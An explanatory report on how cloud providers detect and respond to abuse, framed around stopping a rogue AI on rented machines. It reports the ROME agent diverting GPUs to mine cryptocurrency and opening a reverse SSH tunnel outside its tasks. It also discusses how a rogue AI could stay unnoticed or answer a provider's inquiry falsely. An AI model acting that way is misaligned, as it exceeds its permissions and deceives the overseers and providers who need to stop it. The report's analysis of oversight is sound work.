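These readings pass from the chip through software, so whoever controls that software could forge them. This is mainly a problem for an outside inspector checking on a data centre's owner, because a provider checking on its own tenants normally controls the layer of software beneath theirs. But *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) assumes that a determined adversary could tamper with the chip or the machine around it, and that today's GPUs offer few readings anyone can trust then.

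Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the problem by clamping a sensor around the power cable of a single GPU. From five seconds of current measurements, their classifier could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy on AI models it had not seen before. The most recognisable part of training was the weight update, when power briefly dips. Inference has no weight updates, and a customer can't train a model without them.

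Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of sensor to check whether a GPU was doing what its operator had declared. Kimpson recorded the declared work, which was inference and idling, then flagged anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among the inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. This method needs no examples of forbidden work, but the initial recording must contain only the declared work. If the operator is already running hidden training during that recording, the monitor can learn to treat it as normal and raise no alarm.

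Workload classification has a serious limitation for catching a rogue AI. An AI that had copied itself onto rented machines would mostly be running inference, as every chatbot does, so a classifier might correctly identify the work and still give the provider no reason to stop it. Kimpson's approach is more promising, because a provider would have reason to question a customer that had declared a video-editing business but started running a language model on its GPUs. But ordinary cloud customers don't have to declare their work, and they often change it.

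### The firewall that caught ROME

The developers of ROME, an AI agent trained on Alibaba Cloud, learned from the provider's managed firewall that the agent was misbehaving. They were using reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Their paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that the firewall flagged a burst of violations from their training servers, which were probing the internal network and producing traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

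The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The developers then compared the times of the alerts with their own training records and found that the traffic occurred while the agent was using tools and running code. According to the logs, ROME had started these activities itself. It had diverted GPUs to mine cryptocurrency and opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside a network that an outside computer can use to get back in, even if the firewall blocks incoming connections. None of this was part of its assigned tasks.

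ROME is a real example of cloud security catching an AI that was doing something nobody had requested. The firewall didn't need a special rule for AI, because human intruders also probe networks and mine cryptocurrency. An outside provider would have had good grounds to suspend the servers on the first morning, but it would have struggled to work out the cause, because the alerts fitted a human intruder just as well. The developers needed their own training records to connect the alerts to the agent.

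### Microsoft and the phone recordings

In one Microsoft case, the suspected violation could not be seen from outside. Employees and journalists had raised concerns about the Israeli military's use of the company's technology. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. The company and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents. Then, on August 6, *The Guardian* reported that a military unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms forbid that use, and the company opened a second review.

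On September 25, 50 days after the article, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the reviewers had read the company's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but had not opened any of the customer's files. They found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's account, including information about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked *The Guardian*, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access without breaking its privacy commitments.

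A provider can build a case from its own paperwork, but Microsoft had to know what to look for. Recordings of intercepted calls take up storage space like any other audio files, and they don't attack anyone's computer, so no victim sends an abuse report. Microsoft's first review missed the problem, and the second found it after outsiders supplied precise allegations. A rogue AI running quietly on rented machines would be hard to find for the same reason, and there might be no insiders to tell a newspaper about it.

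Microsoft finished its inquiry in 2026 and planned stricter checks before signing national security contracts, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy* adds that the company will periodically review whether customers are complying with its acceptable use policy, especially in conflict zones. Such reviews are practical for a few large government contracts, but not for every customer who signs up with a credit card.

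### Why most alarms are false

For ordinary accounts, providers have to rely on automated detectors. Even a very accurate detector will mostly flag innocent customers if malicious ones are rare. As a made-up example, a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 20 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It will flag 19 malicious accounts and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged accounts are malicious.

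The provider could check the flagged accounts against a second signal, such as abuse reports. Suppose this signal is less accurate than the first, catching 90% of malicious accounts and wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. About 17 of the 19 malicious accounts would then have both flags, along with only 10 of the 1,000 harmless ones, so about 63% of the accounts with both flags would be malicious.

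Odds make it easier to see why the second signal helps so much. Before any flag, the odds that an account is malicious are about 1 to 50,000. The first detector is 950 times as likely to flag a malicious account as a harmless one (95% divided by 0.1%), so a flag multiplies the odds by 950, making them about 1 to 53. The second signal then multiplies them by 90, making them about 1.7 to 1.

The second multiplication is only valid if the signals are independent, meaning that a harmless account with the first flag is no more likely than any other harmless account to get the second. That is doubtful, because the same harmless activity can cause both flags. For example, a security company that scans the internet for weaknesses will trigger a traffic detector, and the people it scans will send abuse reports. If the second signal wrongly flagged 30% of the harmless accounts that the first had flagged,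 instead of 1%, the provider would be left with 300 harmless accounts and 17 malicious ones.

| Accounts | Malicious | Harmless | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 20 | 999,980 | 0.002% |
| First flag | 19 | about 1,000 | 1.9% |
| Both flags, independent | about 17 | about 10 | 63% |
| Both flags, with a shared innocent cause | about 17 | about 300 | 5% |

A provider should therefore look for signals with different innocent explanations. An honest customer might scan the internet for good reasons, or pay with a card that the bank later reports stolen, but few do both. A second traffic detector would add much less, because the same innocent scan could trigger both detectors. Signals can also be correlated among malicious accounts, since an attacker careful enough to avoid one detector may well avoid the other.

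The same arithmetic applies to the published tests. When Rahman and Tajdari's classifier labelled a run as training, it was right 97% of the time, but 62% of their runs were training. If only 1% of a data centre's work were training, a classifier with the same error rates would be right about a quarter of the time when it labelled something as training. Kimpson had one false alarm in 8.8 hours, which is too few to establish a rate, but if 10,000 GPUs each produced false alarms that often, the provider would have to deal with more than 1,100 an hour.

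### How sure is sure enough?

How much evidence a provider needs depends on what it plans to do. One way to set a threshold for suspension is to compare the harm from the two possible mistakes. If *p* is the probability that an account is malicious, *H* the harm that suspending a malicious account would prevent, and *C* the harm from suspending an innocent customer, suspension does more good than harm on average when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*.

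Suppose a wrongful suspension costs the customer $10,000 and stopping a real attack prevents $1 million of damage. The threshold is then only about 1%. The provider could justify suspending all 1,019 accounts that the first detector flagged, because this would prevent $19 million of damage and cost customers $10 million. But about a thousand customers would be wrongly suspended, and AWS would have trouble persuading an arbitrator that it had "reasonably" determined anything about each of them.

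It would usually be better for the provider to check accounts before suspending them. If an employee needed half an hour for each account, checking all 1,019 would take about 510 hours, which a large provider could manage. In the meantime, it could take a step that harms innocent customers less, such as limiting how many new machines each account can start. The case for suspending before checking is strongest when an attack is causing damage every minute and the provider can see it in the traffic, which is better evidence than a detector's score.

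This reasoning becomes dangerous when the possible harm is enormous. Someone who believes that a rogue AI could kill millions of people can make *H* so large that almost any suspicion justifies a suspension. But the same argument would apply to any customer running a capable model, including thousands of legitimate customers. Even when the possible harm is enormous, a provider needs evidence that distinguishes the dangerous account from the rest.

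### A rogue AI, a legitimate agent or a criminal?

A legitimate AI agent can leave most of the same traces as a rogue one. It may start machines at three in the morning, create keys, run code it has just written and exchange data with a model all day, because its owner rented the machines for that purpose. The two differ in what the people responsible for them want, which doesn't appear in a network log.

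The provider can ask the customer about the suspicious activity. A company will usually be glad to learn that its agent is breaking into other people's servers. But an agent with access to the company's email could answer the provider itself, and might falsely say that nothing is wrong. It would be safer to phone a number that the customer supplied long before the activity began.

Human criminals are also hard to distinguish from a rogue AI. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examines attacks on AI systems in which intruders stole credentials and mined cryptocurrency, and ROME mined cryptocurrency too. Great speed suggests a machine but not necessarily a rogue AI, because criminals have used automated tools for decades and can now use AI agents.

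A provider might become suspicious of an account that loads a very large file onto rented GPUs, runs inference day and night and seems to have no users. The account could be running a stolen model, or it could belong to a start-up preparing its first product. A match between the file and the weights of a known model would be much better evidence, but checking for one would require access to the customer's disk or memory, and help from the developer of the stolen model.

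A provider can stop an attack without knowing whether a thief or a rogue AI is behind it, but the difference matters afterwards. A provider that mistook a rogue AI for a thief might tell the customer to change its keys and then restore the account with the AI still installed on one of the machines. It also would not know to warn the AI's developer, who might be able to look for other copies.

The provider would have the most trouble with a rogue AI that paid its bills and attacked nobody. Nobody would report it for abuse, and its traffic and chip use would look like those of an ordinary AI business. The provider might discover that the account was in a false name, which would be grounds for suspecting fraud. Otherwise it would have to learn what was running on the machine before it had any reason to suspend the account. That evidence would be in the machine's memory, where AWS has promised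 not to look without good reason and where confidential computing could prevent it from looking at all.

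## How fast do providers act against abuse today?

A provider's response to abuse has three stages: detection, decision and execution. Detection lasts from the start of the abuse until the provider learns of it. During the decision stage, the provider weighs the evidence and chooses a measure, which it carries out in the execution stage. Execution is usually the shortest by far, because stopping a machine or restricting a key takes a single command to systems the provider already controls.

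Suppose a rented machine starts guessing passwords at a bank at midnight on a Friday night. The bank's engineers notice at nine on Saturday morning and email the provider. The provider's staff open the email on Monday, decide at eleven that morning to stop the machine, and shut it down ten seconds later. Detection took nine hours, the decision took 50 hours and execution took ten seconds, so a faster off switch would have saved at most ten seconds.

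Some decisions take weeks. Microsoft took 50 days to act on *The Guardian*'s article about the Israeli military's phone recordings, and it presumably spent nearly all of that time checking whether the article was accurate.

Most published measurements leave out the time it takes to detect abuse. Researchers usually measure from when they send a complaint or when a site appears on a public blocklist, because they don't know when the abuse began. They have also mostly studied websites that spread malware or imitate banks. A provider's employee can often recognize a fake bank by opening the page. A machine that probes other machines is harder to judge, because it might belong to a security firm with permission. Providers may therefore take longer to stop an AI that was breaking into computers than these measurements suggest.

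### How long takedowns take

URLhaus, a project of the anti-malware organisation abuse.ch, collects the addresses of sites that spread malware and sends complaints to their hosting providers. In 2018 it notified more than 600 providers over two months, and abuse.ch (2018) found that only 16% of them reacted within six hours on average, and 2% within an hour. The average site stayed up for three days and two and a half hours after the complaint, according to Help Net Security's *Most hosting providers take too long to remove malware distribution sites*. In January 2019, SecurityWeek reported an average of more than eight days.

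These averages are means, so a few very slow hosts can raise them sharply. In 2018, the 15 fastest hosts took less than 75 minutes, while the slowest took more than ten days. In 2019, three large Chinese networks, including Alibaba's, took more than a month on average, according to SensorsTechForum. Alibaba Cloud's firewall later caught ROME mining cryptocurrency, so a company can be good at detecting abuse itself and still be slow to act on outsiders' complaints.

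A newer average is hard to find because the URLhaus figures are unavailable on abuse.ch's *Statistics* page. URLhaus has since recorded more than 3.8 million malware sites and helped take down more than 3 million of them, according to abuse.ch's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. Most of these sites do come down, but the totals don't show how quickly.

The best recent evidence on speed is *ReDence* (2026), which tested an AI system of the same name that investigates suspicious websites by clicking through them as a visitor would. In October 2026 the researchers ran it on sites with newly issued security certificates and found 4,042 scams, which they confirmed by hand. They reported each site to its host as soon as the system identified it. At the first check, 17.7% of the sites were already offline, and a week later 41.3% were. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the increase was due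 to their reports, because some of the sites would have gone down anyway.

The study gives a median takedown time for each type of scam, from 40 hours for fake banks to 163 hours for fake debt collectors. These medians must cover only the sites that went down. In 15 of the 17 categories, more than half the sites were still up after a week, so the median for all sites in those categories would be more than seven days. In earlier tests, ReDence took a median of 44 seconds to investigate a site.

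Of the 71 providers involved, 27 never replied and 18 only acknowledged the reports. The other 26 confirmed that the reports had helped them take down 583 sites, about one in seven of the total.

Registrars, the companies that sell web addresses, can be much faster. Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025), in *INFERMAL*, reported 768 phishing domains to 22 registrars in 2023 and 2024. A phishing domain is a web address that criminals use to trick people into giving away passwords. The domains stayed up for an average of 70 minutes after they appeared on a blocklist, but that average excludes any that stayed up for more than a month. Registrars also can't shut down a machine, as a compute provider can. If a registrar withdraws the address of a fake bank, victims can no longer find the site, but the machine behind it keeps running. A rogue AI on a rented machine might not need a web address.

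Another study, *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025), found that phishing domains lasted an average of 11.5 days after detection. This probably conflicts less with Nosyk and colleagues' result than it seems to, because they counted a domain as removed once it was on hold, while this study measured the time until deregistration. A domain on hold can stay registered for a long time. The registrar NiceNIC (2026) reported that in April 2026 it took an average of two days to respond to complaints.

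| Measurement | Sample | Clock starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| URLhaus figures in Help Net Security | Malware sites, 2018 | Complaint | Mean of 3 days 2.5 hours |
| *ReDence* | 4,042 scam sites at 71 providers, 2026 | Detection and report | 41.3% offline after a week; medians of 40 to 163 hours for those that went down |
| Nosyk and colleagues | 768 reported phishing domains at 22 registrars, 2023–24 | Blocklisting | Mean of 70 minutes for those removed within a month |
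| *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* | Phishing domains | Detection | Mean of 11.5 days to deregistration |
| NiceNIC | 28,176 complaints to one registrar, April 2026 | Complaint | Mean of 2 days to respond |

### What makes a report work

In *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, Vasek and Moore (2012) tested whether complaints make a difference by randomly choosing which malware-spreading websites to report. Within a day, 32% of the sites with a detailed report were clean, compared with 13% of the sites with no report. After 16 days, the figures were 62% and 45%. Short reports that gave few details about the malware worked about as well as no report.

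In *Understanding the Role of Sender Reputation in Abuse Reporting and Cleanup*, Çetin and colleagues (2016) varied whether hosts and site owners received reports from an unknown individual, a university or an established anti-malware organisation. Detailed reports again sped up the cleaning, but the researchers found no evidence that the sender's reputation mattered. This is encouraging for a small company under attack, which can supply good evidence even if the provider has never heard of it.

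Hosts that gave feedback on the *ReDence* reports said the detail helped because it revealed deceptive behaviour their own analysts had missed and let the analysts check each claim themselves, which saved time. A detailed report therefore shortens the decision, because the victim has already done part of the provider's work. Two hosts asked for the most important evidence to come first.

When a victim reports an attack by a rented machine, the exact time is especially useful because providers reassign network addresses. If the victim gives only a date, the provider could stop whichever customer has the address now.

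A report adds little when the provider already has the information. Nosyk and colleagues found that phishing domains they hadn't reported went down after 61 minutes on average, slightly sooner than the domains they had reported. They suggest that the registrars may already have been subscribing to lists of phishing sites. Hosts tend to act on reports of spam and images of child abuse, but they often neglect reports of port scanning, in which a machine tries many ports on other computers to see which are open. An AI looking for a way into a network would probably do a lot of port scanning.

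### When software makes the decision

Providers are fastest when software decides for them. The clearest case is the AWS restriction on access keys that customers have accidentally published. Hercz, in *What happens when you leak AWS credentials*, timed it for the consultancy Xebia by deliberately putting a key in public code on GitHub, the most popular site for sharing code:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
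| 12:33:12 | Hercz publishes the key |
| 12:34:19 | AWS restricts it |
| 12:34:32 | Someone uses the key to look around the account |
| 12:35:08 | Hercz receives a warning email from AWS |

AWS took 67 seconds to detect the problem, decide on a response and carry it out, and it acted before telling the customer. But a stranger who had found the key could still use it 13 seconds after the restriction. Hercz attributes this to the time a change takes to spread through AWS's systems.

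AWS can act this quickly because the decision is easy. It issued the key, so it can check whether the key is real, and a key that anyone can read on GitHub is unsafe whoever is using it. The restriction is also mild, since it doesn't affect running machines. An automatic system that stopped machines because they looked suspicious would make far more mistakes, and each mistake would do the customer more harm.

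The method also covers only the keys that AWS finds. TechRadar's *Exposed AWS credentials stolen within minutes by Github hackers* describes an older case in which thieves took keys from GitHub within five minutes and set up at least 474 cryptocurrency miners in about a week. Investigators from the security company Palo Alto Networks thought the thieves might have been finding keys that AWS had missed. Another company, Truffle Security, later found hundreds of leaked root keys that still worked, according to ThreatCluster's *AWS Security makes an inscrutable choice*. A root key gives whoever holds it the full powers of the account's owner.

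Some customers don't rely on AWS alone. The UK Ministry of Justice's *IAM Exposed Credential Detection and Response* calls the AWS restriction "limited" and describes the ministry's own automatic response, which starts as soon as AWS detects a leaked key. AWS has to worry that disabling a key will break something important, but a customer knows which of its keys are safe to disable.

Cryptocurrency mining is another good candidate for automatic suspension. A miner keeps its chips busy around the clock and often has to contact a known mining service, so software can recognise it without reading the customer's files. But no timeline like Hercz's seems to exist for mining, and providers have published their rules against it much more readily than their enforcement times. They also leave some of the detection to customers. In a guide to its CloudTrail logs, AWS teaches customers to find mining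 and the abuse of AI services in their own accounts.

### Stolen access to AI models

Abuse of AI services has quickly become expensive. Criminals steal a company's cloud credentials and use them to run large language models at the company's expense, which security researchers call LLMjacking. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, November 2026) described cases that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, had worked on that year. The victims included banks, shops and transport companies.

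*LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases. In one of these cases, the thieves made more than 500,000 requests to AI models in under eight hours, or about 17 a second (Sugue, 2026, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*). Another group resold its stolen access for about $60 a month and left one victim with almost $1 million in costs.

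At $100,000 a day, the victim's bill depends heavily on how fast the provider acts. If the provider took as long as the average host in the 2018 URLhaus figures, the victim would owe about $310,000. If it took 70 minutes, like the registrars, the victim would owe about $4,900. If it restricted the key after 67 seconds, the victim would owe less than $80.

AWS's automatic restriction is well suited to this crime because it stops a leaked key from calling the models in AWS's Bedrock service. Some of the thieves got their credentials from public code on GitHub. But others hijacked an employee's logged-in session, which a search of public code for keys won't detect.

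Several victims had never used the AI services before the thieves switched them on, which was another obvious warning sign. A provider could ask the account's owner to confirm before a dormant service starts costing thousands of dollars an hour, or cap spending until the owner replies. Google's researchers advise customers to set such caps themselves.

One thief had also planned for being cut off, by repeatedly creating temporary identities within the victim's account and deleting each after a short time. Meanwhile, the thief watched the billing page to see how much the victim had been charged. Blocking one identity would not have stopped the thief, who was about to delete it anyway. The provider would have had to suspend the AI service for the whole account or find the stolen credentials used to create the identities.

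Charges at some companies reached $1 million "before access was revoked", in Google's words, quoted by Muncaster. That could mean the provider stepped in or the victim changed its own keys. Companies usually call Mandiant when they know or suspect something is wrong, so many of the victims had probably noticed before it arrived. But at $100,000 a day, charges would take ten days to reach $1 million, so whoever revoked access in the worst cases probably didn't act quickly.

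### Intrusions run by AI

AI agents have made break-ins faster too. In November 2025, an intruder using AI took full control of an AWS account in eight minutes, according to TechNadu's *AI-Assisted Cloud Intrusion Compromises AWS Environment in 8 Minutes*. The intruder started with credentials stolen from publicly readable storage, then used 19 different identities in the account.

A year later, AWS watched an AI agent attack a fake server that AWS had set up to attract intruders, as Faisal (2026) recounts in *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*. The agent asked the server what tools it offered and took 348 milliseconds to pick the one that gave out cloud credentials. Within ten seconds it had tried the credentials and opened a second connection. It then took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, about one every eight seconds, including scheduling jobs that would keep it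 in the system. If the server had been real and someone had emailed an abuse report when the attack began, most hosts would not have opened the email before the attack ended.

Elastic Security Labs' *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* (November 2026) describes the fastest example, an intrusion run by an AI. An API call is an instruction from one program to another, here AWS. The intruder sent one every 2.5 milliseconds, much too fast for a language model to think about each, so the AI had presumably launched a script to send them all at once, as a human intruder could have done. The AI's advantage is that it can read the results and choose the next step within seconds, at any hour.

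But the whole campaign lasted 16 days and involved eight identities in four AWS accounts. No provider could have interrupted the burst of 56 calls, and a person could have done little about the eight-minute takeover. Over 16 days, though, even a slow provider has time to act if it knows about the abuse. AWS can restrict a key in seconds, so whoever ended the Elastic intrusion, the delay came from detecting it or deciding what to do.

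An early response is much more effective than a late one. In the first minute of an intrusion, the provider might only have to restrict one key. After ten minutes, the intruder may have made new keys and scheduled jobs on several machines, so the provider would have to find every new key and job or suspend the whole account. After 16 days, the intruder might be in four accounts, and suspending one would leave it active in the other three.

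### Why some providers are slower than others

Money explains many of the differences between providers. NiceNIC's 28,176 complaints in April 2026 amount to about 940 a day. If an employee needed ten minutes for each (an invented figure), the company would need about 20 people working eight-hour days, weekends included. But the complaints concerned only 10,314 domains, so if software grouped them by domain, about seven people could handle them.

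Ten minutes may be optimistic for a difficult case. In the *ReDence* study, human reviewers had up to two minutes per site to judge 60 scam websites and 60 honest ones. They identified 37 of the scams, couldn't decide about 13 and mistook the other 10 for honest sites. They also wrongly flagged four honest sites. A host that hurries its reviewers will make both kinds of mistake.

A small host may charge a customer $5 a month. If a reviewer costs $30 an hour, ten minutes of review uses up the month's revenue from that customer. The host can save money by ignoring the complaint, or by suspending the customer without investigating, which SUZKO's same-day rule might encourage. A provider can easily afford to investigate a customer who pays $1 million a month, but it also has a strong reason not to act until it is sure.

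A provider pays to review suspected abuse and may lose the customer, while stopping the attack mostly benefits strangers. *Behind the Curtain* (2025), an interview study of companies that host many customers' websites on shared machines, lists "Our infrastructure does not care about phishing" as one of its themes. A fake bank page doesn't harm the machine that hosts it, but a cryptocurrency miner takes computing power that other tenants could use, and a thief who runs one may not pay the bill. Providers therefore have more to gain from stopping mining than from stopping a machine that attacks someone else's customers.

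Outsiders can give a provider more reason to act by making abuse costly for it. If an anti-spam organisation puts a host's addresses on a blocklist, the honest customers' email stops arriving, and they complain or leave. Hosts take much more notice of this pressure, and of police inquiries, than of reports from individuals.

Some large networks seem to have improved. According to Spamhaus, several legitimate networks with a long history of abuse began cracking down in the second half of 2025 on botnet control servers, which criminals use to give orders to hijacked computers. In the first half of 2026, Spamhaus (2026) counted 14,952 of these servers, 30% fewer than in the previous six months. The crackdown may have contributed to this drop, since it began shortly before, but criminals may also have moved to methods that Spamhaus doesn't track. The count also doesn't measure how fast anyone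 responded.

A few networks also account for a large share of the abuse. dotmagazine (2026) traced most of a surge in malware addresses in late 2025 to a single provider. In June 2026 the 50 worst networks together had 547,743 malicious web addresses, according to the internet industry association eco (2026). One slow provider that criminals use heavily can therefore allow more damage than dozens of slow ones they seldom use.

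Nosyk and colleagues found that how quickly a registrar removed malicious domains had almost no effect on how many it attracted, probably because a phishing site can steal enough passwords in an hour to pay for itself. Low prices and automation mattered much more. Registrars that let customers register domains or open accounts through software had about five times as many malicious domains. Fast removal did still limit the damage from each domain.

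Some hosts, known as bulletproof hosts, promise customers that they will ignore abuse reports, and criminals pay extra for that. A better report would make no difference, because the host's business depends on not acting. CrazyRDP, a major bulletproof host with machines in the Netherlands, was taken down in late 2025, during what Spamhaus describes as growing pressure from the police. Other companies can isolate a bulletproof host by refusing to carry its traffic, and if it rents its machines from a larger provider, that provider can suspend it. Otherwise the victims need the police to seize the machines, which can take months of investigation.

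## What happens when a suspension is wrong?

A provider that acts quickly has less time to check first, so it will sometimes cut off a customer who has done nothing wrong. In May 2026 Google Cloud wrongly cut off Railway, a platform that runs other people's programs and paid Google about $2 million a month, according to The Stack's *Google Cloud goes rogue again*. Google reversed the decision within minutes, but Railway's customers had an outage of about eight hours.

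### Railway's eight hours

Railway runs its customers' programs on its own hardware, on AWS and on Google Cloud. When it moved onto its own hardware in March 2025, it left its main database and the systems that control the platform on Google Cloud, because it considered the risk acceptable.

On the evening of May 19, Google automatically suspended Railway's production account along with many others. According to *Incident Report*, Railway's own account of the outage (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), Google did not contact customers individually beforehand. Everything Railway had on Google Cloud stopped at once, including its dashboard, its databases and some customers' programs.

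The programs on AWS and on Railway's own hardware kept running, but visitors soon couldn't reach them. A request to a site on Railway first arrives at an edge proxy, a machine that passes it on to the right program. Each proxy kept a temporary copy of a list of where each program was running, which it got from the control system on Google Cloud. At 22:35 UTC the copies began to expire and the proxies couldn't get new ones, so they answered visitors with "not found" errors. At the worst point, nobody could reach any program on Railway, whichever company's machines it was on.

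Railway filed an urgent ticket at 22:22 and also contacted its account manager at Google. Google restored access to the account at 22:29, seven minutes after the ticket, but the machines were still off and the disks were still unreachable. Railway had to recover disks, machines and networking separately:

| Time (UTC) | What worked again | Time since Google restored access |
|---|---|---|
| 23:09 | The first disk | 40 minutes |
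| 23:54 | All disks | 1 hour 25 minutes |
| 01:30 | The first machines | 3 hours 1 minute |
| 01:38 | Networking | 3 hours 9 minutes |
| 02:55 | The dashboard | 4 hours 26 minutes |
| 06:14 | Nearly everything; Railway was only monitoring | 7 hours 45 minutes |

Recovery caused further problems. Customers' updates had piled up during the outage, and Railway held them back so that they wouldn't all start at once and overload the system. The outage had also emptied Railway's caches, so its systems sent GitHub a burst of requests. GitHub then limited Railway's traffic, which kept some users from logging in.

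The times in Railway's account are slightly inconsistent. Khanduri and De Arkland put the suspension at 22:20, but they put the first failures at 22:10 and the discovery of the cause at 22:19. Google most likely suspended the account by 22:10. In that case, the suspension lasted about 20 minutes, and recovering from it took more than seven hours.

The suspension mostly harmed people who had no contract with Google. Railway's users, about three million of them, couldn't even retrieve backups of their databases while the dashboard was down, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage*. One customer made an emergency move to Azure.

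### What was Google looking for?

Google had given no public explanation when InfoQ covered the outage. TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026) comes closest to providing one. It reports that Google Cloud found a surge of abuse, mainly cryptocurrency mining, across many accounts and warned the affected users. This is hard to reconcile with Railway's statement that Google contacted nobody individually. Perhaps the warnings went to an address that nobody at Railway was reading. Google Cloud lets customers name a contact specifically for suspension notices, and a customer who hasn't done so could easily miss one.

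Railway says Google suspended it "incorrectly", and the quick reversal supports this, although Google might also have hurried because Railway was a large customer. One possible cause is nested tenancy. Railway's users run around 10 million services and databases, so it would be surprising if none had mined cryptocurrency. To Google, a miner on Railway's Google machines would look like Railway mining. Nobody has confirmed that this happened. If it did, Google correctly detected the mining but switched off the whole platform when it needed to stop only one tenant.

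### DigitalOcean's 2019 lockout

An earlier mistake at DigitalOcean affected a much smaller customer, and the company published an unusually frank account of it. On May 29, 2019, the customer, Raisup, started ten machines in quick succession and ran them at almost full capacity. According to DigitalOcean, its software for catching cryptocurrency miners checks how hard machines are working, how customers create them, and the customer's payment history. A good payment history normally prevents automatic action, but Raisup was using credit and had no clear history. The software locked the account and powered down the machines an hour and 41 minutes after they started.

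Raisup replied to the automatic support ticket within 13 minutes. An employee unlocked the account after 12 hours but forgot to mark it as allowed to use so much processing power. Raisup restarted its machines, and about three hours later the software locked the account again for the same reason. This time Raisup waited 29 hours for an answer. A second employee refused to restore the account, partly because an older account had used the same login key. After the owner complained on Twitter, DigitalOcean reviewed the case again and restored everything. By then Raisup had been locked out for about 46 of the previous 49 hours.

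Human review failed because the second employee took the repeated alarm as further evidence against Raisup, although it was only the same software reacting to the same machines doing the same work. The shared login key was also weak evidence, since an honest customer can have two accounts. DigitalOcean noted that most people who appeal are abusing the service. A hurried reviewer who denies an appeal will therefore usually be right, and an innocent customer has to overcome the habit of denying appeals.

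The company said it was considering several changes:

- Two employees would have to review an appeal before a final refusal.
- The customer would get a reasoned reply instead of a standard one.
- The software would no longer power down the machines of customers who had been with the company for more than 90 days, and staff would review those cases.
- After an employee unlocked an account, the software would leave it alone for a while.

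It had also approved more hiring, and it planned to use its round-the-clock support staff to shorten the wait.

### Getting back in

Google Cloud customers had been making similar complaints for years. In 2018 an administrator at a firm with wind and solar plants wrote that Google's software had suspended the system that monitored the plants. The Register's *When Google's robots give your business the death sentence* reports that the firm would lose its data unless it sent photo identification of the cardholder, its finance chief, within three days. The system was down for only an hour, but the administrator wondered what would have happened if the finance chief had been on leave.

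Customers who complain that a suspension was wrong are sometimes honestly mistaken. In 2016 Google warned CareSet, a health research company, that one of its systems seemed to be attacking others. CareSet's staff struggled to understand the email and couldn't open the page with the suggested remedy, and after three days Google shut the company off. The chief executive, Fred Trotter, blamed Google's detector in an angry blog post. He then discovered that CareSet had misconfigured its own systems and that outsiders were misusing them (Darrow, 2016, *Here's Why Google Shut Down One of Its Cloud Customers*).

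Small customers can wait far longer than the seven minutes that Railway waited. In May 2026, a Google community manager acknowledged in *Navigating Google Cloud Project Suspensions and the Appeals Process* (ErikaB, 2026) that customers sometimes wait up to three weeks for a decision on an appeal. The manager also warned them not to appeal twice, because a duplicate can send them to the back of the queue. Google's official guidance is two business days, but one customer suspended for suspected intrusion attempts had been waiting for more than eight days (Khaled_m, 2025, *No response to an appeal for a suspension of project*).

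The process can also require information that a suspended customer can no longer access, as Ayer (2025) describes in *Google Just Suspended My Company's Google Cloud Account for the Third Time*. After the first suspension, in 2024, Google asked Ayer to write from the email address on the account, but that address was disabled and the message bounced. Support staff then asked for the project numbers, which Ayer could see only by logging in. When Google suspended the company again in late 2025, Ayer appealed on a Friday and on Sunday received an automatic notice of a wider suspension. Google restored the account on Monday, shortly after Ayer's post reached the front page of a popular programmers' forum, and never explained what had gone wrong.

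One of Ayer's customers had a connection that kept working during all three suspensions, even though it ran through the same suspended project as the other customers' connections. This was harmless for the customer, but it means that a provider that wants to stop a rogue AI has to check that everything in the account has actually stopped.

Publicity also helped Raisup and CareSet. In November 2026, Google mistakenly disabled a developer's Google account, which was an ordinary user account, not a cloud project. Google blamed the software it uses to detect hijacked accounts, according to *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026). Google restored the account within a day, after millions of people had seen the developer's post, but customers without an audience have only the appeal form.

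These stories can't show how often providers make mistakes, because a cryptocurrency miner who loses an account has little reason to write about it. Online platforms in the EU have reversed almost 50 million decisions about users' content and accounts in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026). But that figure covers platforms such as social networks, and there seems to be no similar figure for cloud suspensions.

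### Weak evidence against a large customer

A wrong suspension costs a provider much less than it costs the customer, because the contract excludes liability for lost sales. The provider can still lose the customer, which hardly matters if the customer pays $5 a month but matters more if the customer is large. Railway, for example, announced that it would keep Google Cloud only as a backup, which puts at risk much of a contract worth about $24 million a year.

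Providers have good reason to demand stronger evidence before suspending a large customer, because a mistake would do more harm. Suppose an attack would do $1 million of damage and a wrongful suspension would cost each of Railway's three million users $1 (both dollar figures are invented). The provider would have to be more than 75% sure the attack was real before suspending Railway did more good than harm, compared with about 1% for a small customer who would lose $10,000.

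The provider's own interests push the threshold even higher, because it would lose the customer's revenue while others would bear most of the damage from an attack. It might want to be 95% sure before suspending a customer like Railway, and keep looking for evidence long after suspending would have been worthwhile for everyone else.

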